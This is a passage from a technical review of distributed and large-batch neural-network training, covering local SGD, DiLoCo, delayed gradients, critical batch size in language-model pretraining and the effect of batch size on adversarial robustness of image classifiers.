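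On CIFAR-100, a stronger test, synchronous training with 32 workers and a batch size of 4,096 was 1.5 to 2 points less accurate than small-batch training on three network designs. Post-local SGD with H = 16 matched small-batch training on two of them and came within 0.6 points on the third, so using many workers did not by itself prevent the networks from reaching small-batch accuracy. Extra updates cannot explain the improvement over synchronous training, because the copies in post-local SGD made no more successive updates than the synchronous network did.

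The benefit was smaller on ImageNet. Post-local SGD raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.87% to 76.18% at a batch size of 4,096, but only from 75.64% to 75.65% at 8,192.

Lin and colleagues suggest that local updates help by adding noise, since each worker's small batch has K times the gradient variance of the combined batch. Merging averages most of this noise away, so it probably matters mainly while the workers train separately. Adding simple random noise to the large-batch gradients did not help. The post-local networks also had smaller Hessian eigenvalues, but, as earlier experiments showed, that doesn't establish why they were more accurate.

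### DiLoCo and language models

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) adapts local SGD to language models trained across distant data centres. Each replica of the model usually makes its H updates with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. DiLoCo then treats the replicas' average weight change as a gradient and uses it to make an "outer" update with momentum.

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary data parallelism on models with 35 million to 10 billion parameters. Both methods processed the same amount of text, and DiLoCo's workers merged every 30 updates. The researchers tuned the learning rate and batch size for each method on models with up to 2.4 billion parameters, then used fitted formulas to choose these settings for larger models. The table gives the loss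 on held-out text.

| Parameters | Data parallelism | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | Not reported |

DiLoCo with one replica beat data parallelism at every model size. One replica has nothing to merge, so the advantage must come from the outer update and not from separate training. One-replica DiLoCo is therefore a better baseline than data parallelism for measuring how much separate training raises the loss. Going from one replica to eight raised the loss by 4.0% for the smallest model and 1.5% for the 2.4-billion-parameter model. At 10 billion parameters, one and two replicas tied.

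The small differences at 10 billion parameters depend on how the researchers chose the settings. With a different fitted formula, the one-replica loss was 2.103, worse than data parallelism.

DiLoCo also worked best with larger total batches than data parallelism did. Charles and colleagues' formulas predict that, at 2.4 billion parameters, DiLoCo's best total batch is about 1.7 times the best data-parallel batch when it uses one replica, and 3.5 times when it uses eight. Each of the eight replicas therefore processes less than half the best data-parallel batch. Increasing the total batch beyond its best size hurt DiLoCo much less than it hurt data parallelism.

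Merging less often reduces communication but also lowers accuracy somewhat. Among intervals from 5 to 300 updates, longer ones gave higher loss, though the increase was smaller for larger models. The exception was merging after every update, which gave the highest loss.

### Adding more replicas

*High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) later confirmed a drawback of splitting a fixed amount of training among more replicas. In a simplified model using SGD, dividing the same total batch among several workers creates more noise than giving it all to one.

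Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, describe another problem that can arise from the first update. Each replica's optimizer transforms its gradient before the merge, so the merged update can differ from the one synchronous training would make. Suppose two replicas compute gradients of 3 and −1 for the same weight. Synchronous training would average them to 1 and lower the weight. But an optimizer that keeps only each gradient's sign turns them into +1 and −1, which cancel when merged. Adam also rescales gradients before the merge, but less drastically.

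Belilovsky and colleagues tested 8 to 96 replicas. Optimizers that even out the noise in different directions lost less performance as the number of replicas grew. With 96 replicas, their degradation relative to data parallelism was up to 6% smaller than that of existing methods. Adam also did better when it averaged squared gradients over more steps, which compensates for each replica's smaller batch. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) addresses the performance loss from adding replicas by changing how the replicas' updates are combined.

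In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) found that small batches gave lower loss when language models were trained repeatedly on the same text. Min tried local SGD and DiLoCo to keep that benefit with more parallel workers, but neither gave a clear or consistent improvement.

Workers that train separately between merges can still produce large, capable models. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a 72-billion-parameter model, trained over ordinary internet connections, that was broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size. The models also differed in ways other than training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of merging less often.

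### Training with outdated gradients

In local SGD, fast workers must wait for slow ones at every merge. Asynchronous training avoids this by letting each worker apply its gradient as soon as it is ready. By then, other workers may have changed the weights. With 16 equally fast workers, a gradient is typically 15 updates old. If the delay is τ updates and g is the gradient, an update is:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · g(wₜ₋τ)

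Near a minimum with curvature h, ordinary training with learning rate η is stable if ηh is below 2. Applying each gradient one update late lowers that limit to 1. For example, if ηh is 1.5 and the weight starts at 1, with the minimum at 0, the weight goes to −0.5, 0.25 and −0.125 without the delay. With the delay, it goes to −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75 and 3.625, moving away from the minimum.

For a delay of τ, the limit is 2 sin(π/(4τ + 2)), which is about 0.048 when τ is 32. The largest safe learning rate is then about a fortieth of its value with no delay.

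Experiments on image classifiers also show that delayed updates need smaller steps. *At Stability's Edge* (2019) reports that a delay of 32 increased error on new data even after 2,000 epochs, unless the learning rate was reduced roughly in proportion to the delay. *Distributed SGD Generalizes Well Under Asynchrony* (2019) also found that a smaller learning rate could offset the damage on CIFAR-10, but training took longer.

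For language models, the choice of optimizer can matter more than gradient delay. In *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier*, Zmushko, Petrov and colleagues (2026) studied pipeline parallelism, which places different layers of a model on different devices. When the devices continued without waiting, each gradient was delayed by one update. The table gives the validation loss of a 360-million-parameter model.

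| Optimizer | No delay | One-update delay | Delay with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.612 | 2.890 | 2.640 |
| Muon | 2.578 | 2.590 | 2.583 |

Muon gives the main directions of each update roughly equal size. The correction makes up for the previous update's use of an old gradient. If uₜ is the step computed from the gradient at time t, ordinary delayed training subtracts uₜ₋₁ from the weights at time t. The previous update subtracted uₜ₋₂ when it should have subtracted uₜ₋₁, so the corrected version adds the difference to the current step and subtracts 2uₜ₋₁ − uₜ₋₂.

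Zmushko and colleagues then trained a 10-billion-parameter model with Muon on 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The delay raised the loss from 1.906 to 1.911, and the correction brought it back to 1.906. In their smaller experiments, the delay did more harm at larger batch sizes and almost none in some small-batch runs.

These results apply to a constant delay of one update. In an older pipeline method with varying delays, even the best setup raised validation loss by more than 0.03 with 16 stages. *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation* (2026) also found that performance worsened with more stages. Its remedy, which changes the directions in which Adam scales its steps, reached the same training loss in up to 81.6% fewer updates.

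DiLoCo can also run asynchronously. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. The model averaged 69.8% on text tests when trained on eight asynchronous groups of processors, compared with 70.1% when trained with data parallelism. The two methods did about equally well on image tests.

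In a smaller experiment with processors of different speeds, however, merging as soon as any one group was ready lowered the average text score from 54.4% to 51.4% and the image score from 37.6% to 25.7%. Waiting briefly for more groups restored nearly all of the lost performance.

### Tests under attack

Lin, Charles, Zmushko and their colleagues report accuracy or loss on ordinary data, but no results under adversarial attack. The resilience in the title of the Decoupled DiLoCo Team's paper refers to hardware failures. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that comparisons of DiLoCo with data parallelism have mostly measured loss and rarely performance after fine-tuning.

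More direct evidence comes from federated learning, in which phones, hospitals or other clients train on their own data and merge their models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, describe federated models as at least as vulnerable to adversarial examples as centrally trained ones.

*Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (2023) found that whether federated or centrally trained models are more robust can depend on their clean accuracy. In some tests, the federated models had lower accuracy on both clean and attacked images. When training was stopped at similar clean accuracy for both, the federated models withstood white-box attacks better. This doesn't show that merging made them more robust, because the two kinds of model may also have had different amounts of training.

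The results are also mixed for adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples generated during training. *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning* (2021) reports larger drops in clean and robust accuracy than with central training. The paper attributes these drops to clients' models drifting apart during long periods of local training.

*On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) found the opposite for decentralized methods, in which workers exchange weights with their neighbours instead of averaging them centrally. These models were more accurate than centrally trained ones on both clean images and images altered by AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Some were more robust despite having sharper minima. But in the large-batch tests with ε = 8/255, the centrally trained network also had noticeably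 higher training error, so incomplete training may explain some of its disadvantage.

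## Language-model pretraining, where most text is seen once

The image classifiers in the earlier experiments trained on the same pictures dozens or hundreds of times. A language model usually trains on most of its text only once during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next token. It therefore has little chance to overfit, and batch size mainly affects how quickly the loss falls and how much text that takes.

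### Why a single pass changes the question

Each training step computes the loss on a batch before updating the weights. If the text is new to the model, that loss is a fair estimate of the model's loss on unseen text from the same source. A running average of the training loss can therefore be used to estimate test loss, although it lags slightly because it includes losses from earlier weights.

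When most text is seen once, the gap between training and test loss is close to zero at any batch size. Large-batch training can still give a higher test loss than small-batch training, but its training loss must then be higher too. This differs from the CIFAR-10 networks of Smith and colleagues, which had equal training loss but clearly different loss on test images.

In a single pass, the gradients also average out to the gradient of the expected loss over the whole distribution the text is drawn from, rather than the loss on one fixed set of examples, including its peculiarities, as in repeated training.

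Real pretraining only approximates a single pass over the data. Min points out that training collections contain accidental duplicates and that developers repeat high-quality text on purpose. Even with a single pass, the loss has many minima, which may not be equally good, and the noise of small batches might lead to better ones.

### Small-batch noise in one pass and in many

In *Beyond Implicit Bias* (2023), Vyas, Morwani and colleagues tested whether it does. They trained three models on plentiful data and again on a small subset repeated many times.

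| Model | Single pass | Repeated passes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-5m, 5 million synthetic images like those in CIFAR-10 | 50,000 of the images |
| ConvNeXt-T, an image classifier | ImageNet | 128,000 of the images |
| GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters | C4, a collection of web text | About 100 million tokens |

ImageNet is too small for a long single pass, so they imitated one with ten epochs of randomly altered images.

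With repeated data, the large-batch runs led at first but then stalled, and the small-batch runs overtook them. In a single pass, the larger batches stayed ahead throughout. This is evidence against a lasting benefit from small-batch noise, because such a benefit should have let the small-batch runs catch up, as they did with repeated data. However, Vyas and colleagues compared runs after equal numbers of updates, so the larger batches had also used more data, and the result does not show that models learn more from a given amount of text when trained with large batches.

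A second experiment tested whether noise had led the models to a different region of the loss landscape. The researchers trained GPT-2 with batches of 64 sequences for 2,880 updates, then switched to batches of 512 without changing the learning rate. The loss dropped sharply, then followed the loss curve of a model trained with batches of 512 from the start, shifted to the right. Switching from 512 to 64 instead quickly raised the loss.

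A model with one weight shows how this can happen. As in the earlier calculation, noise scatters the weight with a variance proportional to η/B. If the loss is hw²/2, where h is the curvature, the scatter eventually adds about ησ²/(4B) to the loss, where σ² is the variance of single-example gradients. Raising the batch size from 64 to 512 cuts this extra loss to an eighth. The loss falls quickly to its new level because each update multiplies the old deviation by 1 − ηh. If ηh is 0.1, less than 2% of the gap to that level remains after 20 updates. Vyas and colleagues proved that noise leaves the average path unchanged for any quadratic loss.

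Real losses are more complicated, and two models with the same loss can make different predictions. The researchers therefore measured how far apart the models' predictions were. For each prediction, they added the absolute differences between the probabilities that two models gave to every possible answer, then halved the total. If one model gives three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and another gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the distance is 0.1. Soon after the model switched to large batches, its distance from a model trained with large batches throughout was about the same as the distance between two such models.

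Keskar and colleagues had found a different pattern when they switched image classifiers from small to large batches during training. The classifiers' final accuracy depended on how long the small-batch phase had lasted. They were trained on repeated data, and Vyas and colleagues also found a lasting advantage for small batches in that setting.

The hidden penalty that Smith, Dherin and colleagues derived should still apply in a single pass, since their calculation covers one epoch, but Vyas and colleagues saw no sign that it changed what the models learned. They did find that weight decay could improve single-pass training, so regularization can still be useful there.

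### The gradient noise scale

If noise mostly slows training down, choosing a batch size means trading time against data. McCandlish and colleagues worked out the terms of that trade using the gradient noise scale, N:

N = (sum of the variances of the single-example gradient's components) / (squared length of the true gradient)

The single weight in the earlier noise example has a true gradient of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, so N = 1/0.01 = 100. With a batch of 100 examples, the noise is as large as the gradient.

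To see how N affects training speed, suppose the loss has the same curvature h in every direction. If G is the true gradient, one update with learning rate η and batch size B changes the expected loss by:

−η|G|² + (η²h/2) · |G|² · (1 + N/B)

The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting, which noise increases. The best learning rate is 1/[h(1 + N/B)], and with it the loss falls by:

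|G|² / [2h(1 + N/B)]

Noise therefore divides the progress of each update by 1 + N/B, so training needs 1 + N/B times as many updates as it would with a very large batch. The number of examples processed is the number of updates times B, so it is proportional to B + N. This is 1 + B/N times the smallest possible number.

| Batch size | Updates, compared with the fewest possible | Examples, compared with the fewest possible |
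|---|---|---|
| N/10 | 11 times | 1.1 times |
| N | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10N | 1.1 times | 11 times |

Raising the batch size from N/10 to N cuts the number of updates by more than 80% and less than doubles the data needed. Raising it from N to 10N cuts the remaining updates by only 45% and requires 5.5 times as much data.

The critical batch size is the size above which training needs more data to reach the same loss. The data requirement rises along a smooth curve as the batch size grows, so researchers have to choose a threshold. McCandlish and colleagues chose the point where the batch size B equals N, by which the data requirement has already doubled. Other researchers look for the largest batch that does no noticeable harm, which on the same curve would be much smaller than N.

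Estimating N requires gradients at two batch sizes. The squared length of a batch gradient averages |G|² plus the total variance divided by the batch size B. If this average is 101 for single examples and 2.5625 for batches of 64, the total variance is 100 and |G|² is 1, so their ratio, N, is 100.

McCandlish and colleagues compared this estimate with full training runs on tasks from image classification to video games. It usually predicted the critical batch size to within an order of magnitude, for critical batch sizes from 20 to more than 10 million. Both quantities tended to grow during training, because the true gradient shrinks as the loss falls while the noise stays roughly constant. Larger language models had larger noise scales mainly because they reached a lower loss.

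Their calculation covers only the training loss, and they warned that large batches might still do worse on new data. This matters much less in a single pass, where the training loss and the loss on new data are nearly equal. The calculation's assumption of plain SGD is a more serious problem for language models, most of which are trained with Adam. The simple formula for N also assumes that the loss has equal curvature in every direction.

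### Measuring the critical size directly

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, avoided these assumptions by starting several short training runs, or branches, with different batch sizes from each of many saved checkpoints. They used open language models from the OLMo family with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

The standard batch was 1,024 documents of 4,096 tokens each. A branch with a batch k times larger used a learning rate √k times higher, following the square-root rule for Adam. Every branch trained on 2 billion tokens, which takes about 477 updates at the standard batch size and 119 at four times that size. Merrill and colleagues defined the critical batch size as the largest whose final loss was no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller batch.

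For both models, the critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 16.8 million tokens. The gradient noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude, and for the 7-billion-parameter model it did not follow the same pattern over time. The difference in definitions cannot explain the underestimate, because a batch that does no noticeable harm should be smaller than N, not far larger.

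The loss tolerance may be part of the reason. Late in training, 2 billion more tokens barely lower the loss. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) quotes a formula from earlier work by which going from 300 to 302 billion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.0003, a thirtieth of the tolerance. A large-batch branch could learn almost nothing from its 2 billion tokens and still stay within the tolerance. The plateau shows that larger batches did no immediate damage, but it is weak evidence that the model learned as much from each token with them.

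A longer experiment gives better evidence. Merrill and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter model on 608 billion tokens, then on 50 billion more while lowering the learning rate to zero. One run started with batches of 1,024 documents and doubled the batch size after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. The other two runs kept the batch size fixed. The last column shows how well the model predicts the correct answers to test questions, in bits per byte of text (lower is better).

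| Batch size in documents | Updates (approximate) | Loss before the final stage | Final loss | Final score on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 157,000 | 2.6057 | 2.5486 | 1.000 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 89,000 | 2.5891 | 2.5433 | 1.008 |
| 4,096 throughout | 39,000 | 2.5962 | 2.5506 | 1.019 |

The growing-batch run took 43% fewer updates than the small-batch run and reached a slightly lower loss. This supports increasing the batch size during training, but the evidence against starting at 4,096 is weaker. The run that did so took 75% fewer updates than the small-batch run, and its final loss was 0.002 higher. All three final losses are within 0.01 of each other, a margin that Merrill and colleagues treated as no difference in their branches.

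The order is different for the scores on correct answers, where the small batch is best and the large batch is about 2% worse. Loss on the training source may therefore not reflect small differences on other kinds of text. With only one run of each kind, these differences could also be due to chance.

### Batches as small as one sequence

Merrill and colleagues' "small" batch held more than 4 million tokens. Marek and colleagues tested smaller batches, from 4,096 sequences down to one. Some earlier studies had found that very small batches train language models poorly, and Marek and colleagues traced much of the problem to one of Adam's settings.

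At every update, Adam multiplies its running average of squared gradients by a number, β₂, before adding the newest squared gradient. With β₂ = 0.95, a gradient's influence on the average halves about every 13.5 updates. That is about 6,900 sequences at a batch size of 512, but fewer than 14 at a batch size of 1, where the average depends on very little text and fluctuates a lot.

Marek and colleagues kept the averaging time constant in tokens instead of updates. To change the batch size from B to B′, they set:

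new β₂ = β₂^(B′/B)

The rule raises β₂ from 0.95 to 0.95^(1/512), or about 0.9999, when the batch size falls from 512 sequences to 1. A test of the rule repeated an earlier experiment in which batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than batches of 128 and 256. With only β₂ changed, the small batches did as well as the large ones.

Their most thorough test used a model with 30 million parameters and 600 million tokens of text. For each of four training algorithms, they searched for the best learning rate and averaging times at each batch size. All four algorithms did best with the smallest batches, and the differences between the algorithms grew with batch size. Even SGD without momentum was competitive at a batch size of 1. Training with small batches was also much less sensitive to the settings. At a batch size of 1, Adam came close to its best loss at every learning rate tested.

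With a tuned learning rate, Adam reached about the same loss on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 at batch sizes of 1 and 512. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, a batch size of 1 gave a lower loss than 512, but the large-batch run used default settings from the GPT-3 paper because a search would have taken too much compute. The GPT-2 comparison is stronger evidence because it was better tuned.

### Where the two studies agree and differ

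Each study compares models trained on the same number of tokens and finds a range of batch sizes that give nearly the same loss, but the upper end of that range differs between the studies. Marek and colleagues' 30-million-parameter model did worse as the batch grew, even though its largest batch held only 2.1 million tokens (4,096 sequences of 512 tokens). Merrill and colleagues found no clear harm at 16.8 million tokens.

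The length of training can explain much of this. With only 600 million tokens, a batch size of 2.1 million allows 286 updates. Merrill and colleagues, who trained on about a thousand times as much text, also found that only small batches were safe at the very start. Training of the 30-million-parameter model may have ended before large batches became harmless.

The studies also handle the learning rate differently. Merrill and colleagues assumed the square-root rule, which multiplies the learning rate by 32 when the batch grows from 1 to 1,024. Marek and colleagues found that multiplying it by about 3 worked best. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes the square-root rule as an input to the branching method, not a finding. A different rule might give a different critical batch size.

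In practice, their advice overlaps. Marek and colleagues recommend the smallest batch that keeps the processors fully busy, which takes at least several hundred tokens per device. A single processor may need only a few thousand tokens, but a large cluster may need many millions, so their recommendation is compatible with very large batches.

Neither study contradicts Vyas and colleagues, who compared runs after equal numbers of updates. A larger batch can improve the model more per update while improving it less per token.

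### Choosing a batch size for a long run

Batch sizes counted in sequences are hard to compare because sequence length varies. According to *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), the original Pythia models used 1,024 sequences per batch and OLMo 2 used 512, but both batches held about 2 million tokens. Zhou, Huang and colleagues used a standard batch of 4 million tokens in their experiments with the Qwen3 model design (*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, 2026).

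Schaipp estimated the best size by fitting a formula to many training runs. For a fixed model, if M is the number of tokens in a batch and K is the number of updates, the formula is:

loss = constant + b/M^β + c/K^γ

A larger batch shrinks the second term, but with a fixed number of tokens it also reduces K, which enlarges the third. Loss is lowest where the two effects balance. In the fitted version, the best batch size for D training tokens is 0.667 × D^0.566 tokens, regardless of model size. That gives about 1.1 million tokens per batch for 100 billion training tokens, and 4.1 million for a trillion.

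Schaipp compares this with three earlier formulas. For training on 100 billion tokens, they give batch sizes of 1.1 to 3.2 million tokens, assuming sequences of 4,096 tokens where sequence length matters. For a trillion tokens, they give 4.1 to 15.5 million. All three give larger batches for longer training, but extrapolating any one of them to a much longer run is risky.

A best batch size above one sequence also conflicts with McCandlish and colleagues' formula, in which smaller batches always need less data. One possible reason, based on Marek and colleagues' results, is that if small-batch runs use too short an averaging time in Adam (set by β₂), they perform worse than they could, and the apparent best size is too large. Schaipp's data included a search over learning rates for every combination of model, batch size and training length, but the larger models in one of the two datasets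 used different β₂ values.

Zhou and colleagues found another exception to McCandlish and colleagues' formula. Many recent models are trained with a learning rate that stays constant for most of training and falls only near the end. During the constant phase, small batches needed less data than larger ones to reach a high loss, but more to reach a low one. The reason is the scatter described in the one-weight example. At a constant learning rate, scatter eventually keeps the loss from falling further, and this limit is higher for small batches.

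Zhou and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.0006, for all batch sizes from 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. A lower rate would also have reduced the lowest loss that small batches could reach. Their result shows that a fixed learning rate favours larger batches as training goes on, but not that small batches cannot reach a low loss.

They then compared a fixed batch of 4 million tokens with one that grew from 2 to 4, 5 and 6 million at intervals of 125 billion tokens. The growing batch gave a consistently lower training loss on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Over four such intervals, the growing batch allows about 140,000 updates, compared with 125,000 for the fixed one. Because the learning rate stayed constant, enlarging the batch also reduced the noise much as lowering the learning rate would have. Either difference could have contributed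 to the lower loss.

Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, propose a reason to enlarge the batch during training that does not depend on the gradient shrinking. They moved the weights of untrained OLMo 2 models in random directions and found that gradient noise increased with distance from the starting point. Their method enlarges the batch as training moves the weights away from their initial values. With models of up to 1 billion parameters, it gave a lower loss on held-out text than small or large fixed batches for the same number of tokens, and it needed less than a tenth as many updates as small-batch training. However, training does not move weights in random directions, so the noise measurements are only indirect evidence for why the method works.

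Batch size might also affect what a model remembers from rare text. *Latent Taxonomies* reports an experiment that mixed new facts into the continued training of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, with batches of 32 and 1,024 sequences. At both sizes, the model was best at recalling the facts themselves, worse at extending them to other members of the same category, and worst at extending them to other categories. The strength of these effects varied more than their order. Small and large batches contained the same number of added sequences, so those sequences were a much smaller share of the large batches. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this smaller share from the effect of batch size.

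### When the text repeats

High-quality text is limited, so developers with enough computing power may want to train on it many times. The train-test gap can then reappear. When Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2 with multiple passes over 100 million tokens of web text, smaller batches led to a lower loss on new text.

Min studied the question in more detail with models of 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters, trained repeatedly on the same billion tokens. For each batch size, Min searched for the best learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs. All three models did best with batches of around 64 sequences, or 262,000 tokens, and worse with larger or smaller ones. For the largest model, the loss on held-out text was 2.977 at 64 sequences and 3.124 at 512. Its perplexity, which is the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between, was therefore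 about 16% higher at 512 sequences.

Two formulas based on single-pass training would have given batch sizes 2.9 and 4.7 times larger for the same amount of computation. The best batch size depends on both how long training lasts and whether the text is new.

Unfinished training explains the difference only at first. An epoch contains about 3,800 updates with batches of 64 sequences and 480 with batches of 512, and early on the large-batch model had a higher training loss. Later its training loss fell below the small-batch model's, while its loss on held-out text stayed higher and eventually rose. This is overfitting in the ordinary sense. Keskar and colleagues had looked for the same peak and decline in performance in their image classifiers and not found it. The large-batch model did best after 8 epochs, and the small-batch model after 20.

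Very small batches overfitted too. With 16 sequences per batch, the model eventually had a lower training loss than with 64 but a higher loss on held-out text. Poor Adam settings probably do not explain this, since they would be expected to raise the training loss. Min suggests that the extra updates kept fitting the training text after they had stopped helping with new text. More gradient noise therefore does not always mean less overfitting, at least when it comes with more updates.

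The size of the large-batch gap also depended on how Min presented the repeated text. The table gives the lowest loss on held-out text for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training method | 64 sequences | 512 sequences | Large-batch gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same batches in the same order every epoch | 3.011 | 3.205 | 0.194 |
| Same sequences, shuffled into new batches | 2.977 | 3.124 | 0.147 |
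| Documents cut and joined into new sequences | 2.971 | 3.064 | 0.093 |
| New sequences, with shared and decayed embeddings | 2.946 | 3.030 | 0.084 |

In the last row, the model used one set of embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model) for both input and output, and weight decay kept them small. Together, the changes reduced the large-batch gap by more than half and raised the best batch size for the two smaller models from 64 to 128 sequences. Min attributes this to other kinds of regularization reducing the benefit of small-batch noise. More distinct text also favoured larger batches and more epochs.

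Training with small batches is still slow because each update has to wait for the previous one. When Min allowed time for only 8,000 updates, a large batch on 64 processors gave the lowest loss, but with time for 32,000 updates, a smaller batch on 16 processors did better. So adding processors to enlarge the batch can make the final model worse, even in the same training time.

Min extended the trend to a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens of distinct text and estimated that near-optimal training would take about 214 epochs and more than 22 years. This model and dataset are far larger than those in the experiments, and Min offered the estimate only as an illustration.

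## The 2018 finding that large batches weaken robustness, and its retest

Most of the comparisons so far measured accuracy on ordinary new data. In *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018), Yao, Gholami and colleagues also tested networks trained at different batch sizes against adversarial attacks. The large-batch networks were much easier to fool, even when they classified clean images just as well. A year later, other researchers reproduced the trend, but it disappeared when they raised the learning rate along with the batch size.

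### Robust accuracy at eight batch sizes

Yao and colleagues compared batch sizes on four image classifiers, one trained on MNIST, two on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100. They used only clean images for training, without weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training). Unless noted otherwise, they trained each model until its training loss reached 0.001 or lower. They repeated every experiment at least three times and found consistent results.

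The stopping rule excludes the simplest explanation for a poor large-batch result, that training was unfinished. The researchers then attacked each network with FGSM, the one-step attack. The table shows the first CIFAR-10 network's accuracies in percent. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.02 allows a change of about 5 brightness levels out of 255.

| Batch size | Clean test images | Test images, ε = 0.01 | Test images, ε = 0.02 | Training images, ε = 0.02 | Largest Hessian eigenvalue |
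|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 77.7 | 42.7 | 30.4 | 48.1 | 0.64 |
| 32 | 76.8 | 43.3 | 31.2 | 49.0 | 0.97 |
| 64 | 77.3 | 44.8 | 32.6 | 50.4 | 0.77 |
| 128 | 78.8 | 39.1 | 25.2 | 33.2 | 1.33 |
| 256 | 78.5 | 34.9 | 20.0 | 25.3 | 3.34 |
| 512 | 79.3 | 25.1 | 12.9 | 14.2 | 16.9 |
| 1,024 | 78.5 | 21.6 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 51.7 |
| 2,048 | 77.3 | 16.3 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 80.2 |

Between batch sizes of 16 and 2,048, clean accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point, while robust accuracy at ε = 0.02 fell from 30.4% to 3.8%. Lower clean accuracy therefore cannot explain the drop. Of the test images that the network classified correctly before the attack, 39% were still classified correctly under attack at a batch size of 16, and 5% at 2,048. Robustness rose slightly up to a batch size of 64 and declined only above that.

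The large-batch network was also vulnerable to attack on the training images. Every network classified all of these images correctly before the attack, but at a batch size of 2,048 the attack changed the network's answer on 96% of them.

### How two equally accurate networks can differ under attack

A network's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its predicted class changes. Clean accuracy depends on which side of the boundary each image falls, and robust accuracy also depends on how far the image is from the boundary. A network can classify every image correctly even when most of them lie close to the boundary.

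Suppose a network gives each image the score au + bv and labels it "cat" when the score is positive. Here u measures a broad pattern and is 1 for every image of a cat and −1 for images of anything else. v measures a fine pattern that ordinary images never contain, so it is 0 for all of them. With a = 1, the network classifies every ordinary image correctly whether b is 0 or 50.

An attacker who can change u and v by 0.02 each can lower a cat's score from 1 to 0.98 if b is 0. If b is 50, the score can fall to −0.02, and the network gives the wrong answer. Ordinary training cannot reduce b, because the gradient for b is proportional to v, which is 0 in every training image. Weight decay would gradually shrink b, but Yao and colleagues did not use it.

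Something similar happens with real photographs. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, found that they could remove certain spatial frequencies from the training images with almost no effect on clean accuracy. Yet networks differed greatly in their sensitivity to changes at those frequencies. Ma and colleagues argue that training teaches a network to use the relevant information correctly but barely constrains what it does with the rest.

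They compared SGD with Adam and RMSProp, an algorithm similar to Adam, on seven datasets. Clean accuracy was similar, but the SGD networks were much more robust to random noise and to two kinds of adversarial attack. The way a network is trained can therefore change its robustness with little effect on its clean accuracy. These experiments compared algorithms rather than batch sizes, so they do not show that a larger batch makes a network more sensitive to irrelevant patterns.

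### Three more networks and a repeated row

Robust accuracy also fell on the other three networks, by different amounts. Each cell in the table shows the change from the smallest batch to the largest.

| Network | Batch size | Clean accuracy | Attack size | Robust accuracy | Largest Hessian eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 64 to 2,048 | 99.2% to 99.0% | 0.2 | 53% to 19% | 0.49 to 44.3 |
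| CIFAR-10, second network | 256 to 2,048 | 79.2% to 79.0% | 0.02 | 38% to 16% | 0.62 to 4.30 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 64 to 512 | 70.8% to 68.6% | 0.02 | 34.5% to 28.4% | 0.022 to 1.09 |

The second CIFAR-10 network has four convolutional layers, two more than the first. At a batch size of 256, the networks had nearly the same clean accuracy, but the second was almost twice as robust (38% against 20%). This suggests that network design can affect robustness as much as a large change in batch size.

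The effect on CIFAR-100 was the weakest. Robust accuracy fell by six points and clean accuracy by two, so part of the drop in robustness may reflect a less accurate network. The experiment also in effect compares only three batch sizes, because one of the rows for 256 and 512 probably repeats the other's results by mistake. The two rows agree in six of eight figures, including the Hessian eigenvalues and both robust accuracies on test images, and differ only slightly in the two results for attacked training images. Two separately trained networks would hardly ever match so closely. The conference version contains the same rows.

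One of the paper's conference reviewers considered the small datasets its main weakness and asked for tests on at least 100,000 examples. Another pointed out that all the networks used rectified linear units. Yao and colleagues responded with experiments on smoother units, and the second reviewer accepted these as some support for the findings.

### Sharper weights, but not sharper inputs

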